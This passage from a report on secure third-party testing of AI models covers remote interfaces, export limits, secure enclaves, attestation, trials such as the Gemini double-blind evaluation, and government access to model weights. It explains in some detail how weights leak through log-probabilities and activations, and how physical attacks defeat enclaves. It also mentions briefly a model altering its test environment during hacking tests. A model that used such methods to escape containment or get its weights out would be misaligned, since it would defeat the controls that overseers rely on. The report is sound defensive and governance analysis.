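The compression gap is the easiest to close because the developer can serve compressed copies itself. Thinking Machines released Inkling in two formats. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the full version needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory and the compressed version at least 600 gigabytes. If the developer offers evaluators only the full version, they will miss any safeguard failures caused by compression.

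Merging the model with a second one is harder to test remotely. The evaluator could upload the second model and have the servers combine the two, but no service described here offers that. The best available substitute is probably to train an adapter on the skill that the second model would have contributed.

Evaluators also can't see which model is answering them. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes swap in a compressed or weaker model when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone, and that updates during an evaluation can invalidate earlier results. Even when the provider is acting in good faith, if a swap makes the model look worse at hacking for two days, the evaluator may mistake that for a real limit on the model's abilities.

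Evaluators can catch most model swaps by running the same prompts every morning and comparing the log-probabilities. A clear change means that the model or the way the servers run it has changed. As with on-site tests, only a comparison with the public weights after release can show that the developer published the model they tested.

The evaluator can also check the fine-tuned model's results after publication, without repeating the training, if the developer stores the evaluator's adapter and hands it over. The evaluator attaches the adapter to the public weights and reruns the tests, and similar scores would confirm the earlier results. The evaluator would then hold a hazardous file, so this only makes sense for groups that can protect it.

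### What leaks through the answers

Even a model's plain text outputs leak something, because a developer can train another model on them so that it picks up some of the original's abilities. This practice, called distillation, is common and often done openly. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in Inkling's final training phase.

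An evaluator, or someone who has taken over the evaluator's account, could collect an unreleased model's answers for the same purpose. A cap on the number of answers helps, but a cap on gigabytes hardly does, because a million tokens of English text take up only about 4 megabytes. As with a leak of the weights, the loss is small unless the developer withholds the model or the answers come from a version that evaluators trained to be dangerous.

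Log-probabilities reveal more about a model's weights than text does. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used log-probabilities to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the exact hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo (the number of values it passes from layer to layer) and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

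The final layer turns a few thousand internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Each set of scores is a point in a space with 100,000 dimensions, but because only a few thousand values went in, all the points lie in a subspace with only a few thousand dimensions. Similarly, dots on a sheet of glass hanging in a room each have three coordinates, but after seeing a few dots, an observer can tell that they all lie on one flat surface and how that surface is tilted. With enough outputs, an observer can count the dimensions of the subspace, which gives the model's width. The subspace's tilt gives the final layer itself, except for a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the outputs.

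Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies, got OpenAI's permission before extracting its layers and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Such defences may hinder outside evaluators, because restricting log-probabilities limits one of the best tools for measuring rare dangerous answers.

The leak exposes only a small part of the model. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, the final layer has about 260 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier methods for copying a complete network from its outputs don't scale to commercial language models. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends last-layer extraction one layer deeper, where the shape of the outputs can reveal a narrow point in the network. This reveals only the network's structure, which becomes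 public with the weights, so an open-weight developer can share log-probabilities more freely than a closed one.

### Why raw activations should stay on the server

Activations are more dangerous to export because they come from inside the model and can reveal its weights. Many of a model's building blocks are linear maps, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Someone who sees enough inputs and their outputs can work out the weights.

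Anyone with d independent input-output pairs from a linear map with d inputs can solve for all its weights, however many outputs it has. For example, if a map has two inputs, one output and two unknown weights, and the inputs 1 and 2 give 8 while the inputs 3 and 1 give 9, the weights must be 2 and 3. Either pair alone would leave many possibilities. For the 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, 8,192 independent pairs are enough, at least in principle, to fix all 67 million weights. A researcher who exports activations for a million tokens, an ordinary amount for training a probe, has over a hundred times that many pairs.

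In practice, rounding makes the values less precise, and a model has nonlinear parts between its linear maps, so someone trying to recover the weights would need the values directly before and after each map. But an interface built for research on internals is likely to provide those values. Charnock and colleagues also warn that gradients make it easier to recover a model's parameters.

Exporting activations doesn't reduce the amount of data a thief has to take, though. At two bytes per number, the 8,192 inputs and outputs take up about 270 megabytes, twice as much as the matrix they reveal. More generally, ten megabytes of results can't contain more than ten megabytes of information about the weights, however cleverly somebody designs the experiment. A developer can therefore limit theft by counting the bytes exported, without understanding what each experiment does.

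The rule does not hold for a thief who already has a closely related model, such as the public base model from which the developer trained the new one, because that thief needs to steal only the differences. The rule also covers only the channels that the developer counts, so it excludes information that leaks in other ways, such as through the timing of responses.

### How much data may leave

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte. If no more than 1 gigabyte may leave per day, copying it would take 1,000 days, far longer than the pre-release window. Inkling has 975 billion weights and takes up 600 gigabytes in its compressed format, so copying it would still take about 600 days.

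The same limit protects a smaller model much less. A model with 65 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, as is common, takes up 32.5 gigabytes. In a test of 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, 1 gigabyte a day adds up to 28 gigabytes, or 86% of the model. So the limit should depend on the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, and it should cover all accounts together over the entire test. A ban on large files isn't enough, because someone could split the weights into small pieces.

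If a developer limits outgoing data to 1% of the compressed file's size, the limit for the 65-billion-weight model would be 325 megabytes over four weeks, or about 12 megabytes a day. The table shows the size of each type of result for a million tokens, and how long it would take to send at the looser limit of 1 gigabyte a day.

| Result for one million tokens | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
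| One probe score per token, at two bytes | 2 MB | 3 minutes |
| The text itself | about 4 MB | 6 minutes |
| One layer's activations (8,192 numbers at two bytes) | 16 GB | 16 days |
| Scores for every entry in a vocabulary of 100,000 | 200 GB | 200 days |
| Activations of all layers in an 80-layer model | 1.3 TB | 3.6 years |

One layer's activations take up 16 kilobytes per token, so under an export limit of 12 megabytes a day, an evaluator could export them for about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text. That is too little for useful research on activations, and a limit high enough for such research would also let the weights out. The analysis therefore has to run on the server, and only summaries should leave. An evaluator can upload a probe, which for this layer is about 16 kilobytes, have the server apply it to a million tokens, and export 2 megabytes of scores. The evaluator can also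 train the probe and search for hidden triggers on the server.

If the evaluator's analysis code runs on the server, it runs alongside the weights and could hide them in its results, so its output should have the tightest byte limit. The limit on the model's responses to prompts can be looser, and needs to be, because reinforcement learning run from outside produces a lot of text. If 264 hacking challenges take ten attempts each at 50,000 tokens per attempt, one pass produces 132 million tokens, or about 530 megabytes. That would exceed the 1% limit on its own, even though these responses are nearly useless for stealing weights.

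Developers have published little about their limits on outgoing data. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, but it gave no figure. Evaluators need to know the limit before they design their tests, because an experiment that needs 16 gigabytes of activations has to be redesigned if the limit is 325 megabytes.

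## How does a secure enclave let evaluators test weights they cannot see?

On the developer's machines, evaluators can't hide their questions or be sure which model is answering. A secure enclave addresses both problems. The hardware hides the weights from the evaluators, the tests from the developer, and both from the computer's owner, and it signs a statement of which software is running. Only the results that both sides agreed to release leave the enclave.

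### From a key in the chip to a result

The industry calls this technique confidential computing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes its main mechanism as memory encryption, in which the machine encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the core of the machine's operating system can't read an enclave's memory, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch or alter a running program.

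For a model test, Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key. The maker publishes a certificate for the public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One party starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. The chip creates a new key for that session and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software in the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, with keys that exist only inside the protected memory.
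3. As the enclave starts, each layer of software, from the firmware up to the test program, computes a hash of the next layer before that layer begins to run.
4. The chip signs the list of hashes. This signed statement is the attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated and a random number from the party that asked for the statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
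5. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. Neither has to rely on the other's check.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tests over connections that only this enclave can decrypt.
7. Each side reads the code that the other wants to run. The enclave runs it only after both approve.
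8. The enclave sends the results to whichever side the two agreed should have them.
9. The enclave shuts down and destroys its keys, which makes anything left in memory or on disk unreadable.

The party that starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other advantage. To help the evaluator write the test code, the developer can supply a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one and returns outputs in the same form. The evaluator debugs the code on the fake model, then sends it to run on the real one.

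The developer and evaluator can't easily review each other's code when that code is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting either side redact parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code does arithmetic and can't send the test questions to the developer. An open-weight developer has less to hide, except for its training code, which worst-case fine-tuning depends on.

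Attestation verifies which program runs, but not that the program is harmless. An approved program could still hide pieces of the weights in its results, so an enclave needs a limit on outgoing data, just as a remote interface does.

### What reproducible builds add

A signed hash shows that the enclave runs a particular piece of software, but not what that software does. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the hash. To trust the enclave, an evaluator has to read the source code, confirm that it doesn't allow such changes, and then confirm that the hash came from that code.

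Evaluators usually can't use a hash to match ordinary software to its source code, because two people who compile the same code often get slightly different files. The compiler may write the date into the file, for example, and any difference changes the hash. A reproducible build gives everyone who compiles the source code an identical file, so the evaluator can compile it, compute the file's hash and compare that hash with the one in the attestation.

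Most evaluators won't want to compile an operating system, but someone they trust can do it for them. Everyone who rebuilds it honestly gets the same hash, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

### Tying a result to one file of weights

An evaluator also wants proof of which model produced a score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this built at the University of Cambridge. Its enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test questions, runs the test, and signs the hashes together with the result. It then publishes the signed statement in a public log. Nobody can recover the weights from their hash, so publishing it before release does not reveal them.

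This works better for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compute the file's hash and look for it in the log. A match shows that the evaluator tested this exact file. Comparing log-probabilities before and after release gives weaker evidence, because small differences could come from rounding or from a small change to the model. A closed model has no public file to compare, so Schnabl and colleagues propose that the developer also serve customers from an enclave, so that each answer comes with a signed link to the tested model.

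But the hash changes if the developer converts the weights to another format after the test, even though the model behaves the same. Compression is the most common case. Schnabl and colleagues compress the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one. A developer that releases two formats, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, could cover both this way.

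They mention that the same step could cover fine-tuning. The statement would then show that a dangerous version came from fine-tuning the published weights with a particular script and set of examples. That would address part of the concern about gpt-oss, whose worst-case training outsiders could review only from written descriptions. It wouldn't show that the training was any good, because a weak recipe would get an equally valid signature.

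### The trials so far

The first trial between two organisations, in 2024, mainly tested whether they could agree on a computation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined ran it with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic on a Microsoft cloud machine. The machine had an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU (the type of chip that runs most large AI models) to support enclaves. GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret questions.

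Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), a second account of the trial, says only that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave, so the two times may cover different steps. Participants complained that they had to see too much technical detail and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture.

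Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in an Amazon enclave that uses only ordinary processors (CPUs). To fit the model into memory, they compressed the weights to half a byte each. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with an ordinary GPU running the model at higher precision.

| | Enclave on CPU | Ordinary GPU |
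|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The scores were reasonably close, with most of the loss probably due to compression, but the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with a CPU that has no enclave, and the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as that CPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a test that needs 132 million tokens, as one pass through OpenAI's hacking challenges might, would take more than two years on one machine. A CPU enclave is therefore useful for little beyond short question sets in a pre-release window. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times.

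The trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the most important so far, because both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on August 27, 2026. AVERI tested the model with reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, hacking, self-harm and hate speech. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The PySyft software managed the approvals. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers, and that the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

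Neither the announcement nor the technical report by Trask and colleagues gives any scores, so readers can't judge whether the tests found anything or whether the enclave changed the results. The trial is still evidence that two organisations will trust an enclave with real secrets. It added secrecy but didn't make the testing deeper, because the evaluators sent prompts and graded answers, which is black-box testing. Google and its partners call the model frontier-class, although its uncompressed weights fitted on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

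Computing speed was no longer the main obstacle, according to Trask and colleagues. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. Part of the code also went unreviewed, because Google runs Gemini on software with its own components and replacing them with open ones would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. An open-weight developer would probably have an easier time, since it has to make its model run on public software by the release date.

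In a double-blind test, the developer can't see the questions, so it can't tell whether a bad score comes from a flawed question. It couldn't catch an error like the one OpenAI corrected in ProtocolQA during the gpt-oss study. The evaluator could agree in advance to show the developer a few questions if the result would delay the release, and then retire those questions.

### How much an enclave slows a model down

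Trask and colleagues write that the enclave slows computing by less than 5%. They didn't measure this in the trial but took the figure from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chip. The report on the 2024 trial gives a figure below 5%, which also comes from another source rather than its own timing.

Independent measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, found just under 1% extra delay on an H100 with a model of about 32 billion weights and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), which tested the same generation of chips, found less than 7% for most ordinary queries. Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation, seems to do worse with ordinary software. *The Serialized Bridge*, from the enclave vendor Phala, reports that a server can produce 13–27% less text, though better software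 reduced the loss to single digits. NVIDIA reports minimal overhead on Blackwell.

The most detailed figures come from another vendor, Tinfoil, which sells enclave services. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured the delay between tokens on servers with one or eight GPUs. Confidential computing increased the delay by 1% to more than 100%, depending on the software and how busy the server was.

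The slowdown varies because it occurs only when the CPU and the GPU exchange data or commands. Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, since the data there never leave the chip and don't need encryption. In an enclave, each exchange has to pass through a staging area in ordinary memory, where one side encrypts it and the other decrypts it. A program that gives the GPU a lot of work per command therefore slows down very little, while one that sends thousands of tiny commands is delayed by each of them.

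An enclave's overhead depends on the type of work. With good software, 5–10% is a reasonable guess for plain question-and-answer tests, but overhead is higher for tests that inspect or train the model.

### Looking inside a model in an enclave

Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested inspection at a realistic scale by running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in a Tinfoil enclave on eight H200 GPUs. He used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI that copies out a model's activations as it runs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, reports that the enclave slowed the model by 6.7% without the inspection tool and by 33.4% with it.

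Most of the extra loss occurs because the inspection tool stops the software from sending GPU operations in bulk. Normally the software records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them with a single command. The tool has to interrupt the model at each layer to copy activations, so it turns the recording off and the CPU sends every operation separately, with encryption overhead each time. When McCann-Sayles and Verma turned off the recording without attaching the tool, the enclave's penalty was nearly as large as with the tool attached.

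Their timings, apparently from a different model, also show that the enclave isn't the largest source of slowdown. Turning off the recording made the model about 3.6 times as slow even without an enclave, so the further third that the enclave adds is tolerable by comparison. They think the tool could keep the recording for the layers nobody is inspecting, which would reduce both slowdowns.

GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so this was a test of speed and feasibility. A more complete plan for secret weights is *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It has three main parts:

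- an enclave that holds the weights and the tests,
- a standard interface through which evaluators request measurements of the model's internals without receiving the weights themselves, and
- a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract through the results.

The proposal also analyses possible attacks and describes three ways to set up the system, which distribute trust differently between the parties. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the measuring interface, and it suggests a pilot facility for this. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that Pour Demain has demonstrated a version of such controls, with activation capture, steering and input gradients. They don't describe anyone trying to smuggle weights out through it, which would be the more useful test, because a demonstration with cooperative users and public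 weights is weak evidence of how well the controls prevent leaks.

OpenMined claimed in its programme for a public event in November 2026 that institutional design, rather than physics or economics, is now the obstacle to deep audits. This is fair for prompt-based tests and perhaps for reading activations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious and notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use. The organisers of the November event planned to propose a European pilot with an evaluator, a governance partner and a leading developer.

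### Has anyone done worst-case fine-tuning in an enclave?

No public account describes an outside evaluator training a large model to be as dangerous as possible inside an enclave, so this apparently hasn't been done. Ordinary fine-tuning in an enclave works, at least for public models. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two of them, with 31 billion and 70 billion weights, on servers with eight GPUs, and measured how much the enclave slowed training. They also mention working with the company Workshop Labs on further training of Kimi K2-Thinking, a large Chinese open-weight model.

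| Model and GPUs | Training adapters only (LoRA) | Training all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 32.3% slower | 18.0% slower |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 29.7% slower | 21.0% slower |

Adapter training slows down more because it does less arithmetic per step but sends nearly as many commands. At these rates, a run that takes ten days outside an enclave would take 12 to 15 days inside one. That delay would be serious but not prohibitive in a pre-release window of three or four weeks. Each figure comes from a single short run, typically 80 to 100 training steps, so the last digit is unreliable.

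Speed is probably the smaller problem. Worst-case fine-tuning takes many rounds, and if both sides have to review every code change, as in the 2024 trial, forty half-hour reviews would take each side 20 hours. They could avoid this by approving one general training program at the start, then letting the evaluator run it with different data and settings. Tinker's design would suit this well.

Fine-tuning inside the enclave would prevent the developer from reading the evaluator's training data, as it can on a remote interface. It would also prevent the developer from noticing abuse, unless an automatic check ran inside the enclave too. Abuse would be less dangerous than on a remote interface, though, because the evaluator can get only approved outputs from the altered model, which disappears when the enclave shuts down.

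Three practical problems remain:

- Tools. An enclave gets much of its security from blocking outgoing connections, but a web browser, which testers would want for biology, needs them. Evaluators could load a saved collection of web pages and papers instead. Hacking challenges would have to run on practice machines inside the enclave, or outside it over a channel that both sides have approved.
- Crashes. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the keys for the disk exist only in protected memory. If the machine fails on the eighth day of a training run, the saved copies on its disk are unreadable. Somebody would have to arrange for a second enclave to hold a copy of the keys.
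- The developer's recipe. The enclave could run the developer's training code without showing it to the evaluator, which would be a real advantage over other arrangements. But Google couldn't reduce even its code for running a model to functions on an approved list, and training code is usually more complicated.

None of these looks impossible, but they take a few months of engineering, so a team that starts when the model is finished won't be done in time. An open-weight developer that wants outside evaluators to fine-tune its model in an enclave should practise on its previous model, which is already public.

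### More than one machine

The Gemini trial used one GPU. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves on the H100 couldn't span several GPUs, but tests of GLM-5.1 and tests by Verma and Drean show that an enclave can now span eight GPUs in one server. Trask and colleagues haven't yet built enclaves that span many servers, which they call their next milestone.

One server can run most open-weight models. A server with eight H200 GPUs has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Inkling's compressed version would fit, but the full version would need newer GPUs or a second server. Training takes more memory because the machine also has to store gradients and other intermediate numbers. Adapter training needs little extra memory, but training all the weights of a very large model would need several servers, so full fine-tuning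 is the step evaluators can't yet do in an enclave for the largest models.

Connections between GPUs are a weak point even inside one server. According to Verma and Drean, Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send each other, but the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200, doesn't. The enclave keeps other software away from those links, but someone who opened the machine and tapped them could in principle read activations, which can be used to work out the weights. The test of GLM-5.1 ran on this older generation.

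Larger clusters also leak information through timing. The report on the 2024 trial warns that the pattern of communication between GPUs could reveal details of how a model works, even if every message is encrypted. This is a minor worry for an open-weight model because it mostly concerns the architecture, but it matters more if the enclave is running secret training code.

### Trusting the chip maker and its firmware

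An enclave moves trust from the other party to the company that made the chip. In Trask and colleagues' account, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, so the user still has to judge whether they would. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the user gets information about the software from the chip, not from the operator of the hardware. If the maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, or if a chip's secrets leak, attestation from that source is worthless.

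Using a GPU enclave means trusting at least two manufacturers, Intel or AMD for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU. The CPU's lowest-level software, its firmware, is also closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild and check it. Trask and colleagues argue that this is less worrying than it sounds. The attestation shows which version of the firmware is running, so evaluators can refuse an outdated one, and every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. This is a good argument that a dishonest cloud company couldn't exploit the firmware, but it does little to address an accidental flaw, which would expose every customer equally. NVIDIA's firmware is closed too, and Verma and Drean couldn't explain some of the delays they measured because the cause lies inside it.

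Schnabl and colleagues point out that if the same test runs in enclaves from different chipmakers, readers can rely on whichever attestation they trust, which makes a forged result harder to pass off. But each enclave holds a copy of the weights and the tests, so breaking any one of them exposes both. A developer worried about theft would therefore do better with one enclave, even though a public that doubts the result would prefer several.

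In the Gemini trial, the roles were less separate than they are in theory. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google owned the model, operated the cloud machine, and signed and checked the attestation reports. The operating system's source was public, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds because the builds include Google's private signing keys. Google's weights were as safe there as anywhere else. The evaluators' prompts were protected from ordinary access by Google's staff and from accidental use in training, which is an improvement over sending them through an API. They were not well protected against a determined attempt by Google to read them. Nobody has suggested that Google made one, and doing so would put its reputation at serious risk, but the trial would have tested the idea better with an independent cloud company and an independent check of the attestation.

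Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain models in hacking tests, because a model that altered its test environment would change the hash and the machine would halt. That seems too optimistic, because the hashes in their design describe each layer as it loads, and their remote login example shows that someone can change a program afterwards. An enclave would need to repeat its measurements during the test to catch this tampering.

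### Physical attacks, and why it matters where the machine stands

An enclave encrypts its memory, but someone who can open the machine can interfere with the memory chips. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on BadRAM, a memory-aliasing attack that tricks a processor into treating two addresses as separate when both refer to the same place in memory. BadRAM broke AMD's enclaves, and AMD issued firmware updates. Later in 2025, two more attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory. Together they defeated protections on Intel and AMD server chips, and TEE.fail recovered keys that the chips use for attestation.

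All three attacks needed physical access to the machine or its memory modules, at least briefly. In response to the later two, Intel and AMD said their memory encryption is not designed to stop such attacks. That is fair, since the products mainly protect cloud customers from software attacks. But the limit matters to evaluators and developers, because one of them may own the machine and so have physical access to it.

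An attacker who steals the attestation key from one machine could use it to sign a false statement that another, ordinary computer is a genuine enclave. A developer that checked only the signature would then send its weights to the attacker. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only chips whose identities it recorded in advance and whose location it knows.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still provides "significant defence-in-depth", meaning that it is useful as an extra layer of protection but shouldn't be relied on alone. ANSSI sees the main benefit as making attacks harder for the machine's host and for other customers who share the machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls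 the resistance of current enclaves to attackers unclear, says that new chips could be needed, and estimates that enclaves will be ready for evaluations by inspectors in one to four years. The ICML proposal, by contrast, describes the technology as production-ready, although the two papers may assume different attackers.

More attacks on real set-ups would help settle the question. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to equip two servers with eight H100s each, let independent teams attack the servers' attestation, and publish the results. The plan is sensible, but the choice of attackers matters because Lucid Computing works in this business.

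Until then, the safest assumption is that whoever has the machine in their building could, with effort and skill, get into the enclave. What they would gain depends on who they are:

| Where the machine stands | Who could tamper with it | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's data centre | The developer | The evaluator's tests, or a forged result |
| An independent cloud company | The company's staff | The weights and the tests |
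| The evaluator's premises | The evaluator | The weights before release |

The developer's own data centre is the best place for the weights, because the developer already has them and doesn't need to move them. The evaluator's tests are less safe there, though still much safer than on an ordinary remote interface. The evaluator can accept this risk if it holds back some test questions until after the model's release.

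An evaluator's premises are the worst place to host a model that the developer may still decide not to release. If the developer does release it, a stolen copy soon loses its value, but the tests stay valuable much longer, especially questions about weapons, which no developer should see. An independent cloud company is therefore a good compromise for most open-weight releases, if it has no stake in the model or in a competitor.

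Enclaves might also help where visits are politically difficult. A Chinese developer and a British evaluator could each send their file to a machine in a third country, without entering the other's offices or seeing the other's file. Both would have to trust American chip makers, which a Chinese company might refuse to do for its best closed model. It has less reason to refuse for weights it plans to publish in three weeks. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this.

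## What changes when the testing moves into a government facility?

An enclave requires little trust between a developer and an evaluator. When testing moves to a government facility, the developer gives a public body the weights and must trust it to guard them, run only the agreed tests and delete the weights afterwards. In return, the testers can do almost anything to the model, and they can use questions that the law forbids them to show a company.

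There seems to be no public record of a developer transferring weights to a government facility so that a government could test a model before its release. There is one well-documented case of a government laboratory receiving a developer's weights for its own use, and many government tests probably needed no transfer.

### Who holds the copy

A headline about a government "getting access" to a model can describe three quite different arrangements.

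Government staff often query the model through the developer's API. Even if they work in a guarded building, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can close the account at any time.

A model can also run in a classified cloud, a data centre that a cloud company operates for secret government work, with no connection to the public internet. The developer supplies a copy, the cloud company stores and runs it, and government staff query it from secure terminals. The developer's engineers can't log in from their office, so to remove the copy they depend on the cloud company's cleared staff (people the government has vetted to handle secrets) and on their rights under the contract.

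The best-known evaluation of this type concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing what Anthropic's Claude models might reveal about building such weapons. Anthropic has said that it placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret cloud environment for the tests. The NNSA and Anthropic later built a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear topics.

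An agency can also receive the weights on a computer it owns and runs. The agency can then copy, alter or delete them, and the developer can only ask it not to.

| Arrangement | Who holds the copy | Who can delete it | Who can read the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through the developer's API | The developer | The developer | The government and, unless it agrees not to look, the developer |
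| Classified cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company, on the instructions its contracts allow | The government and possibly the cloud company |
| Government machine | The government | The government | The government |

### What CAISI's agreements cover

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024, when CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, that promised access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI has since renegotiated those agreements, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing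 as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called both partnerships ongoing.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the most detailed public account. When it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. The total seems to include tests done after release, so it's unclear how many came before. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

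The announcement contains nothing about weights, where copies are stored or how long the government may keep them. NIST writes that developers "provide CAISI with models", which could mean giving it the weight files or an account for using the model. An account is more likely for most of the 40 evaluations, since most outside testing before release runs through an API.

A tester on a classified network normally can't reach a developer's public API, and can't send classified questions to the developer's servers. A test with classified questions therefore needs a copy of the model on the classified side, either in a secure cloud or on a government machine. The agreements permit testing in classified environments, but that doesn't mean CAISI has done any.

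Outsiders can't easily settle this question because the texts of the agreements don't appear to be public. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters in June that details of the May deals had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Only the participating companies may read the White House's newer framework for reviewing models, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

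Government testers can do useful work without holding the weights. In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for security weaknesses, and NIST (2025) reports that both companies made improvements as a result. UK AISI credits the in-depth access the companies gave, which included non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A developer can provide both without handing over the weights. These were closed models, though, whose safeguards stay in place after release.

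### The briefcases at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The model would be for researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In May, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

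Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on August 28 that the Venado computer was running o3 on a classified network. Vox reports that the model arrived in May and the machine moved to the secure network in August, but the laboratory's announcement could suggest that the move came first. Either way, the weights were on a government-controlled computer with no connection to the wider internet.

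Los Alamos National Laboratory was using o3, not evaluating it. Its listed purposes include studying how plutonium ages and strengthening guardrails against biological threats, and staff type questions into the model from their desktops much as anyone else would. OpenAI had been selling access to o3 since April, so the delivery had nothing to do with a release decision. In January 2025, the laboratory mentioned separate, earlier projects with OpenAI that had evaluated o1's reasoning abilities.

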